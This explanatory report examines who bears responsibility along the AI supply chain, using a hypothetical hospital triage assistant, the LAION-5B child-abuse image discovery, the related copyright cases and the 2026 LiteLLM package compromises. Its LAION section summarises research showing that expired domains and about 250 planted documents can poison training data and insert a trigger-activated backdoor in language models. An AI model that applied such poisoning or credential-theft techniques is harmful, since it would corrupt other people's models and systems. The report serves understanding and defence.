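# The AI supply chain and where responsibility falls along it

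## What the AI supply chain is and what responsibility means in it

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations whose data, software, computing, models and services go into an AI product. Few AI products come from a single company. A firm that sells a chatbot to dentists usually gets most of its parts from others: another company trained the model, a third owns the computers it runs on, volunteers wrote much of the code, and people on another continent may have labelled the data. This arrangement is efficient because each organisation can stick to what it does well, but it makes it hard to tell who should have prevented the harm when a product hurts someone.

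Upstream means nearer to the makers of inputs, and downstream means nearer to the people who use the product or feel its effects. Both terms are relative, so a company that rents out computers is upstream of the company that trains a model on them and downstream of the factory that made the chips.

### From web pages to a patient

An invented product, a triage assistant for a hospital's emergency department, can serve as an example. A nurse talks to an arriving patient, the assistant turns the conversation into a note, and a model uses the note to suggest how soon a doctor should see the patient.

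This chain begins with data. A company collects text from the web in bulk, most of it written for other purposes. It then pays annotators to label examples, rank answers and remove violent or abusive material. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that AI companies often outsource this work to people in low-paid, insecure jobs in the Global South, through firms such as Sama.

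The next part of the supply chain is software. Engineers usually assemble AI systems from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that are often free to reuse and tend to depend on other packages. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites a 2018 count which found that two popular toolkits for building models, Caffe and TensorFlow, relied on more than 130 other libraries and 97 modules respectively. The researchers who did the count also showed that a flaw in one of those modules, a package for numerical work called numpy, could crash programs built on TensorFlow, though a hospital buying a triage assistant has probably never heard of numpy.

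The next step is training, a long calculation that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Training takes specialised chips, which one company designs and another manufactures, and most developers rent them from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The result is a base model, a general-purpose model that other organisations build on. Its developer can release the weights, which lets anyone who has them run and alter the model. Or it can keep the weights and charge customers to send requests to the model over the internet, so it keeps control of the model after the sale and can change it while customers are using it.

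A smaller firm then turns the base model into a triage tool. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new data (here, old triage notes with the urgency that doctors assigned) to change its behaviour. It also buys a speech-to-text component from another company and connects everything to the hospital's patient records. The last step is deployment, which means putting the system to use. The hospital tests the assistant on its own patients, who are at the end of the chain and chose none of these companies. It also chooses settings and monitors how the assistant performs. Under the EU AI Act, the hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider is the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name.

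### Why the chain is really a network

The chain can loop back on itself, and its roles can overlap. Nurses correct the assistant's notes. If those corrections go back to the fine-tuning firm or the developer of the base model to improve the next version, the hospital becomes a supplier of data as well as a customer. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large AI suppliers can refine their models in this way on data from customers who are also paying for the service. A single cloud company can also appear at several points in the chain, for example by hosting the base model, selling the speech component and storing the hospital's records.

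Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that the output of one AI system increasingly serves as input or training data for another. Because many different inputs can lead to the same output, a bad result is difficult to trace to a single source.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) is the most extensive published attempt to measure the size of the real network. The team began with 36 large model developers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and searched Google for news of each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022. A language model then extracted pairs of organisations and the relationship between them, such as supply, investment or regulation, from more than 13,000 documents. That gave about 9,700 actors. After the team removed rarely mentioned names, unclear or ended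 relationships and repeat reports, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained.

The map contains many loops. In one, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the technology company G42, which helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which committed to buying an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. In a loop like this, no company is clearly upstream or downstream of the others. The best-connected 10% of companies also accounted for about 80% of the ties between companies, with the greatest concentration in chips and computing. A fault at one of those companies could affect many products, although the figure counts reported relationships and does not directly measure revenue or market share.

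The map's entries seem to contain few errors. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were right in every field, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one described a completed deal as a proposal. The map's omissions are a bigger worry. It is based on public documents, so it leaves out private contracts. Nearly all the documents are in English, they were found through a search engine set to San Francisco, and paywalled pages were often missed. Because the search started from big model developers, the map covers fewer of the actors further from them, and the filter removed any actor that appeared fewer than three times. The firm that fine-tuned the triage assistant would quite likely be missing. The map also links organisations rather than components, so a hospital could not use it to find out which version of which model was running on its wards.

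### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Suppose the company that makes the speech component releases an update. The new version transcribes better on average, but it garbles a few medical terms when the speaker has a certain accent. These small errors in the notes cause the triage model to rate some very ill patients as less urgent than they are, and one of them is harmed. Hopkins and colleagues work through almost the same case, but with a model that estimates sepsis risk instead of the triage model. Who is responsible depends on which of several meanings of "responsible" is intended.

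One kind of responsibility is a duty to prevent harm, which applies before anything has happened. The speech company could have tested its update on more accents. The fine-tuning firm could have refused untested updates, and the hospital could have checked a sample of notes each week. Several organisations can owe this duty at once, and one doing its part does not excuse the others.

A duty to repair begins once the harm has started. Hopkins and colleagues separate halting a harm, which they call recourse, from correcting it, which they call repair. The distinction matters in the triage case because the hospital can halt the harm immediately by switching the assistant off, but only the speech company can fix the speech model.

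Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it need not fall on whoever made the mistake. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that a society may hold a party liable because that party can afford to pay or because of its position in a hierarchy. Theories disagree about who *should* be liable.

Moral blame is narrower. In the account that Cooper and colleagues take from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a person or organisation is to blame for a harm if it caused the harm through some fault. The speech company's update helped cause the patient's injury, but if no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the company might owe a repair, and perhaps money, without deserving blame.

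People often confuse these meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against treating responsibility as only liability, because focusing on who must pay draws attention away from who must explain. Explaining is the core of accountability. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition much of this literature adopts, calls an actor accountable when it has to justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the press, that can question it, judge it and possibly impose consequences.

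A party can also have a duty that it is unable to carry out. Hopkins and colleagues hold that a remedy must be achievable, and that the parties must either agree to it or have no choice. They use different hypothetical markets to show how much this varies. If the hospital buys each part from a separate firm, it can replace the triage model with a rival's, but that won't help if the rival relies on the same speech component. If one large company owns every part, it can trace a fault more easily but has little incentive to admit it. These are thought experiments rather than observations, but they make it plausible that a market's structure affects who gets a remedy.

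### Many hands and short sight

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome and there may be no obvious person to answer for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the problem at four levels. Inside a company, no one person makes all the decisions. Separate groups write separate parts of the program, and some parts come from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Hardware can also fail, and it can be hard to tell a hardware fault from a fault in the code.

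Machine learning involves even more people, because a firm that builds on a ready-trained model also depends on everyone who helped make it. It also gives developers a new excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that tests show to be 94% accurate. Its developers could dismiss any particular mistake as one of the expected 6%, even when carelessness caused it. The maker of the triage assistant could say much the same about the patient with the garbled note.

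Nissenbaum was writing about software that one vendor put together and sold. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the situation has since changed in kind, because the many hands now belong to separate organisations, each of which keeps running its own part. The result is what they call the accountability horizon, the point in the chain beyond which an organisation cannot see who supplies or uses what. An organisation generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms that those deal with, but beyond that it is guessing. The developer of the base model may not know that a hospital is using it to sort emergency patients. The hospital may not know that the speech component exists as a separate product, or that it recently changed.

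This is a problem for any rule that requires someone to assess risks in advance. Assessing the triage assistant properly requires knowing both how the model was built and how the ward uses it, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows both. They suggest partial remedies, such as making suppliers check who their customers are or tracking data as it moves between firms, but concede that customer checks reach only a step or two along the chain.

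*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user of a system may be unaware of a risk that came from upstream. A supplier may know of the risk and not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not know that it created the risk. Or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers are combined, and first appear in use. A law can force a supplier to disclose what it knows, but in the other two cases there is nothing yet to disclose, and only testing the assembled system or monitoring it in use would reveal the problem.

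The horizon also depends on people's choices. Cobbe and colleagues describe suppliers that use standard contracts to reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and to disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through its use. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through a chain of models as a technical problem that people can solve. If they are right, some of what lies beyond the horizon is hidden by choice.

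### What engineers took to be their job

Being able to see further along the chain would change little if the people who build the parts did not think it was their job to look. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) asked 27 AI engineers and researchers from large and small companies, universities and open-source projects how they dealt with the questions about possible harms in ethics guidelines. Many did not deny the harms, but thought that dealing with them was beyond their power or was the job of someone else, nearly always at another point in the chain.

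One participant compared the work to making machinery for pipe factories. A customer's customer might turn the pipe into gun barrels, but "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, who assembled translation demos from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, saying "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side." But responsibility did not end up with the client either. A technical lead at a firm selling virtual-reality software to defence clients was glad that programme managers, rather than engineers, dealt with the users.

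Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand how anyone else's part works. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s, and it is a sensible way to write code. It causes trouble when they apply the same habit to people and treat whatever lies outside their own module, including anyone it might injure, as someone else's concern. More ordinary pressures reinforced the attitude. One engineer had no working hours set aside for such questions, and some teams had contractors document a model's limits. Writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compared this to Nike, which at first denied responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes because a subcontractor ran them.

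Some interviewees did act. One engineer watched footage that a client had sent for an "object tracking" project, saw garment workers on 15-hour shifts, and realised that the software would report them for resting. Her team let the project drop in priority until the client gave up. Another team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn software that finds faces into software that identifies them, though a determined person could still have done it with more effort. So an engineer far from the end user can have some, though not complete, control. In the first case, it seems to have helped that the engineer had looked at the data herself.

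The interviews covered only 27 people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so they cannot show how common these problems are. They also predate the boom in AI products that began with ChatGPT. But they do show how a harm can go unaddressed even when everyone involved is competent and nobody means ill. People can also be unaware for different reasons: the hospital has no way to see the speech company's update, while the engineer who made it may be able to find out where it goes but never ask.

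Real cases are messier than the triage assistant, but the same four questions can be asked of each:

- What went wrong or changed, and at which point in the chain?
- Who could have prevented the harm, given what they controlled at the time?
- Who knew about the problem, and when?
- Whom did courts, regulators, customers or the public hold to account, and did that organisation have the power to prevent the harm?

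## Training data: the LAION-5B image dataset

LAION-5B is one of the best-documented collections of training data from the web. It is a list of about 5.85 billion images with captions, which a small German non-profit called LAION released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. In December 2023 a researcher at Stanford University reported that some of the images on the list showed child sexual abuse. Outsiders could work out what had gone wrong because LAION had published the whole list. They could not have done the same with the private datasets of most large AI companies.

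### How LAION built the list

The raw material came from Common Crawl, an organisation that has saved copies of web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot of about 3 billion pages roughly every month. Many pages attach a short description to each image for people who cannot see it. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains how the team extracted the address of every image that had such a description. About 300 small rented machines then downloaded the images, and software discarded tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters.

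Around 50 billion images still remained, too many for people to look at, so the team filtered them with another AI model, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that a photo of a dog and the words "a dog" have similar lists. The team measured the similarity between each image and its caption as a cosine, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the images and left just under 6 billion.

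This filter tested whether a caption fitted its image, not whether the image should be used, so an illegal photograph with an accurate caption would pass. LAION ran other automatic filters for illegal content, but Schuhmann and colleagues warned that these were "far from perfect". They deliberately kept material that was merely offensive or pornographic so that researchers could study it, and gave every entry a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. About 3% of the images counted as unsafe, and users could exclude them.

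LAION published addresses, captions and scores, but not the images. Storing hundreds of terabytes is expensive, and distributing billions of other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. Publishing links avoided much of this, but it split control of the dataset among three kinds of organisation. Website operators can replace or delete the images on their sites. LAION decides which addresses are on the list. A company that trains a model chooses when to download the images and which ones to use. In its legal disclaimer, LAION says it is not responsible for what the links lead to.

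Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. Yet in the same paper they presented Stable Diffusion as an example of what the dataset made possible, and thanked Stability AI, the company behind that model, for its "continuous financial support". The advice was sensible, but nobody could enforce it, and LAION had little reason to try.

### What Stanford found

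David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, started the investigation in September 2023. He told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that an outsider had spotted what looked like illegal content in the dataset and had failed to get anyone to act. The first sample produced no matches, so the team looked for a better method.

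The law forbids people to go looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several indirect methods instead of opening the images. Thiel started with the entries that LAION's own scores rated as most likely to be unsafe and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes a kind of fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then used the CLIP numbers of confirmed images to find others with similar content, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates to put through PhotoDNA. Thiel also used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for abuse images not yet in any database.

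The search found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) adds that the team examined more than 32 million entries, or about half a percent of the list. Thiel began with the most suspicious entries, so the total can't be estimated by multiplying the count by 200. But about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so earlier users had probably downloaded illegal images that nobody could find any more. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the search had found.

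Some people had suspected the problem for years. 404 Media found public chats from 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed whether their datasets might have picked up such images. In the same year, outside researchers reported explicit and violent material in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor, and LAION responded by improving its labels. Thiel told Hendrix that everything known before the Stanford study was anecdotal, partly because anyone who searched deliberately risked breaking the law. This ignorance differs from that of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed, because the legal risk gave people a good reason not to look.

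LAION could have checked legally, however, because child-safety organisations keep lists of fingerprints that let others detect known abuse images without seeing them. Thiel believes that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had consulted one of these organisations. Instead, it relied on its own software and a list of keywords, some of which made little sense. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept, and an image model can barely recognise what it describes. According to Fortune (2023), Thiel had the impression that the builders were AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures.

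Companies that trained models could also have avoided most of the known abuse images by leaving out every entry with an unsafe score above 0.95. LAION supplied the scores for free, and filtering by them would have taken almost no effort. When LAION later matched its list against the databases, the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99. The cut-off would have missed 92 of the images in Thiel's data. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad subset of the dataset that included the entries marked unsafe.

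### Withdrawal without recall

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published its report. In its account of the clean-up, LAION (2024) complains that it learned about the images from a Bloomberg journalist, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first. Earlier notice would have let LAION stop new downloads sooner, but would not have affected copies people already had.

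LAION kept its datasets in public repositories that record every change, so deleting only the few thousand links to abuse images would have shown people where to find them. To hide those links, LAION removed tens of millions of entries at once, most of them harmless, selecting entries with a high unsafe score and suspicious words in the caption. To find known abuse images without opening any links, it compared more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation with fingerprints of its own images. It released the corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, with about 5.5 billion entries.

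The comparison, which also used data from Thiel, produced 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION overstates this result when it calls it a strict upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands. The comparison used exact fingerprints, which stop matching if any detail of the file changes, and the databases contain only images that somebody has already reported. The figure is an upper bound only for known files on the list, while Thiel's higher guess also allowed for images that no database contained.

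LAION urged everyone who held the old version to delete it or clean it by comparing it with the new one, but could not force them to. No central organisation holds the images. As Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out, this makes it hard to clean an open dataset or stop it spreading.

Trained models were even harder to deal with, because deleting images does not change the weights of a model already trained on them. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of further models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them specialised in explicit content, and recommended that hosts stop distributing those without safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.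 Anyone who had already downloaded it could still use it.

It is uncertain how much the illegal images changed these models. The Stanford report says that a model can combine what it has learned about children and about sex, even without examples of abuse, though the abuse images probably still have some influence. If models can do this, cleaning the list would not have been enough to make them safe. The developers' choice to train one model on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography also mattered.

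### When a link changes owner

The abuse images were apparently online when LAION collected their addresses. An address that led to a harmless picture when LAION recorded it can also lead to something else later, because website owners rent their domain names and sometimes stop paying. Anyone can then rent the name and decide what the old addresses show.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for expired domains in ten image datasets and found that an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures, for about $60. To see whether anyone still downloaded the images, they bought six domains for each dataset and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. Their own servers returned an error message instead of a picture, so they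 altered nobody's data.

They also tested whether such a small share would matter. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. In 60% of trials, the model misidentified a picture they had chosen in advance. A second test targeted the filter that Stable Diffusion uses to block unsafe images, which flagged a picture they had chosen more than 90% of the time.

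Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this. But even without an attacker, about 183 million of the dataset's 408 million images differed measurably from the originals within nine months of its release. Most of the domains they sampled still had the same owner or were up for sale. Two companies that downloaded the dataset a year apart would have trained on noticeably different pictures.

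The usual defence is for the curator to publish a fingerprint of each image, so that the downloading software can reject any file that has changed. The curators of six of the ten datasets adopted this defence. But with exact fingerprints, the software also rejects images that a website has merely resized. LAION computed fingerprints of its images in early 2023 because of this study, and they proved unexpectedly useful when it later compared them with the child-safety databases.

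### How few documents are enough

Fingerprints only reveal changes made after the curator has seen a file, so they don't protect against material that was malicious from the start. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, undermines for language models the earlier assumption that size offered some protection because an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be impractical with billions of documents.

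The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another name for weights), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed a small number of documents into this text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked reliably with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack was just as successful.

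The simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is much less dangerous than leaking data or writing insecure code on command. The largest model was also small by the standards of 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers how such hidden behaviour might affect AI agents, concludes that the result makes these attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. The backdoor study also did not show that the same number would work on image models. Still, its result means that a curator who checks a random sample of a huge dataset would be very unlikely to notice an effective attack.

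### What the courts asked

The best-known lawsuits over this dataset and the models built on it concern copyright rather than safety. They raise different legal questions for the organisation that made the list and for a company that made a model.

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued LAION in Hamburg because it had downloaded a preview of one of his photographs in 2021 while matching images with captions. The picture was on the website of an agency that banned automated programs. According to a court summary translated by the picture-industry association CEPIC in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the dispute is about this copying, since the published dataset contains no images.

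The regional court dismissed the case in September 2024 because German law allows copying for scientific research. The appeal court agreed in December 2025 and added a second reason, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). The law also lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically, unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form. The court held that the agency's ban, written in ordinary language, did not meet this requirement at the time. Companies could use the dataset commercially, but the research exception still applied because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

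Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy and said the open question was whether the law excused it. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) expected the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

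Kneschke could sue over copying because LAION had downloaded his photograph to check it against its caption. If LAION had passed on the links without checking the images, it would have made no copy. A ruling against LAION could therefore discourage curators from checking images, unless the court allowed copies made for that purpose.

Model makers also need to know whether the same exceptions cover training itself. In 2025, a Munich court ruled that they do not, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. According to the headnotes on the state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), the exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not those made while training the model. The case has gone to appeal. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, took the opposite view in a case against Google. His opinion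 was that the exception usually does cover training, provided that the developer does not take works from obviously illegal sources, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). The opinion does not bind the court.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. In June 2025, near the end of the trial, Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025, finding that the model's weights do not store the pictures, but later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim because early versions of the model sometimes reproduced its watermarks. Stability blamed its users for those images, but the judge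 held the company responsible because it had controlled what the model learned from.

So the English court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. A developer that rents computers can often choose which country they are in, and therefore which country's law applies to the copying. LAION, a German association being sued in Germany, did not have that choice, although it had far less money than the company whose model made the dataset famous.

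### Who should check the data

One view is that whoever trains a model must check the data, because the developer chooses what goes into the model and profits from the result. An opposing view is that only the curator can do this efficiently, because one check by the curator would serve every developer. Otherwise each developer would have to repeat the work, and many would have no access to the databases of child-safety organisations.

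For known illegal images, the reply is largely right. LAION's clean-up required no new science, nobody had to look at the images, and every later user benefits. LAION, a non-profit with limited resources, finished the work in about eight months once it had the right partners, and it could have sought their help before releasing the dataset. It now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web use lists of known illegal images, because automatic filters alone are not reliable enough.

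The curator cannot do all of the checking, because only the developer has the files that the model will learn from. So many images change within months that a developer who downloads from an address in 2023 may get a different image from the one LAION approved there in 2021. It takes little effort to check the files against published fingerprints and to leave out entries with a high unsafe score. The developer is also the only one who knows what the model is for. Pornography may be reasonable material for a study of content filters but a terrible choice for an image generator that anyone can run without supervision.

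A developer that buys data from a commercial supplier such as Mercor, which suffered a breach in 2026, can require checks in the contract and refuse to pay if the data fails them. Users of a free dataset have no such contract, and LAION told them plainly that it had not finished checking the data. A company that uses the dataset despite that warning takes on responsibility for checking it.

Neither side has an easy way to find a few hundred malicious documents among billions. The developer can at least test the finished model for strange behaviour, though a backdoor may go undetected unless the tester happens to use its trigger.

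## Open-source software: the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Data suppliers depend on other people's software too. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed a breach in spring 2026 and linked it to LiteLLM, a free program that attackers had compromised in March. In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again by a different route. Both times, attackers added password-stealing code to an official release, which computers around the world installed automatically.

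### What LiteLLM does and why it holds keys

Anyone may read, change and reuse open-source software, usually for free. LiteLLM is an open-source program that sits between an application and the AI models it uses. AI companies expect requests in different formats, so switching between them normally requires separate code for each. With LiteLLM, a developer writes every request in one format and the program translates it. According to LiteLLM's documentation, this works for more than 100 models, and the program can send a request elsewhere if the first service fails.

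To do this, LiteLLM needs the user's keys, secret strings that work like passwords and tell an AI company which customer to bill. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that the program handles keys for every service it connects to, so one break-in can expose them all. The computer running LiteLLM often also holds passwords for databases and cloud accounts.

Few people download LiteLLM by hand. Python programmers get most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public library. A project lists the packages it needs, and an installer fetches them along with any packages they depend on. The installer usually takes the newest version unless the project names an exact one, which is called pinning. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month. A bad release can therefore spread to thousands of organisations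 before anyone has looked at it. Some of them never chose LiteLLM and have it only because another tool, such as a framework for building AI agents, depends on it.

Some users make theft easy even without a compromised release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten LiteLLM installations on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no key. LiteLLM's maintainers can choose safer defaults, but only the organisation running an installation can take it off the public internet.

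### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack started with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. According to Trend Micro, an attacker stole a key from Trivy's build system in late February. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its keys, but not all at once. By its own account, the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used keys that still worked to publish malicious versions of Trivy. Aqua could have ended the attack by cancelling every old key before issuing new ones.

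The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component to malicious code. Users who had pinned an older version by its label, a common precaution, therefore got the attackers' code. Pinning to a fingerprint of the file, as dataset curators do to guard against altered images, would have been safe.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build system, the automated pipeline that tests and publishes each release. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline downloaded the newest Trivy on every run without checking its version or contents. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), adds that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which stored the long-lived keys for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read those keys, although it didn't need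 them.

LiteLLM could have fixed any of these weaknesses beforehand. Pinning Trivy to a fingerprinted copy would have kept the malicious one out, unless the pinned copy was already malicious. Running Trivy in a separate environment would have protected the publishing keys even then. The AI-testing company Giskard (2026) lists much the same mistakes and adds that nobody at LiteLLM replaced the keys after the Trivy compromise. It also considers it unfair to blame the maintainers, who were victims of a fairly sophisticated campaign. That seems right about moral blame, but LiteLLM still had a duty to prevent harm, and these precautions would have taken little effort for a project with so many users.

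On 24 March the attackers used the stolen keys to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that this bypassed the normal release process, so the public source code stayed clean and inspecting it would not have revealed the attack. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from each computer and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's own.

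A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Without it, the attack might have gone undetected for days. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that version 1.82.8 kept starting new copies of itself until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the finding through the firm FutureSearch. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion of the problem, and someone using the project owner's account closed it as "not planned".

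LiteLLM says the malware was online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* gives a conflicting timeline, in which FutureSearch discovered the malware only at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check their systems. It also says users of its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image used pinned versions.

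### What Mercor and its customers lost

Mercor has confirmed a security breach and that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. Mercor did not answer questions about the claim, and it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data. Security researchers thought TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain a link between the LiteLLM attack and the gang's claim but does not prove one.

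The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding, but attributes the breakdown of the data to court filings and the hackers. The samples make a serious theft likely but don't establish its size.

The total number of victims is even less certain. In August the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the March attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), the potentially affected companies included Nvidia, Samsung and Salesforce, but CloudSEK described its figures as reconstructed exposure that needed independent verification. CloudSEK was estimating who could have been exposed to the malicious code, and some of those organisations may have lost nothing.

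Mercor's customers included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They worried more about their training methods, such as how they select data and what they tell annotators to look for, than about contractors' personal details. Several rivals had trusted Mercor with this information, so one breach could expose all of them. The Next Web reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. LiteLLM was beyond these companies' accountability horizon, because a customer rarely knows which free packages a supplier's engineers have installed. But they controlled how much they told Mercor and could have demanded security checks in their contracts.

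The contractors had much less power. On 1 April Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor.io Corp. in a federal court in California. She alleges that poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud, and that Mercor did not adequately monitor an open-source component it relied on. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* counts at least seven class actions against the company. Some of the allegations go beyond the breach to how Mercor collected, monitored and shared workers' data.

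Mercor is an obvious defendant. The contractors gave their data to Mercor, and it decided how long to keep the data and which computers could reach it. It could also have pinned LiteLLM to a fixed version or waited before updating. But it had no control over how LiteLLM's developers stored their publishing keys. The courts will have to decide how much checking of a free component was reasonable.

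The breach does not seem to have ruined Mercor. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company had lost Meta but was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. As for the attackers, Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

### October: the key that nobody cancelled

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build system, began signing its Docker images and hired outside experts to look for flaws, but these measures did not stop the second attack. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the cause to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team quickly noticed, removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled the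 master key.

On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool. The tool held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The token gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM project there. The attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI services.

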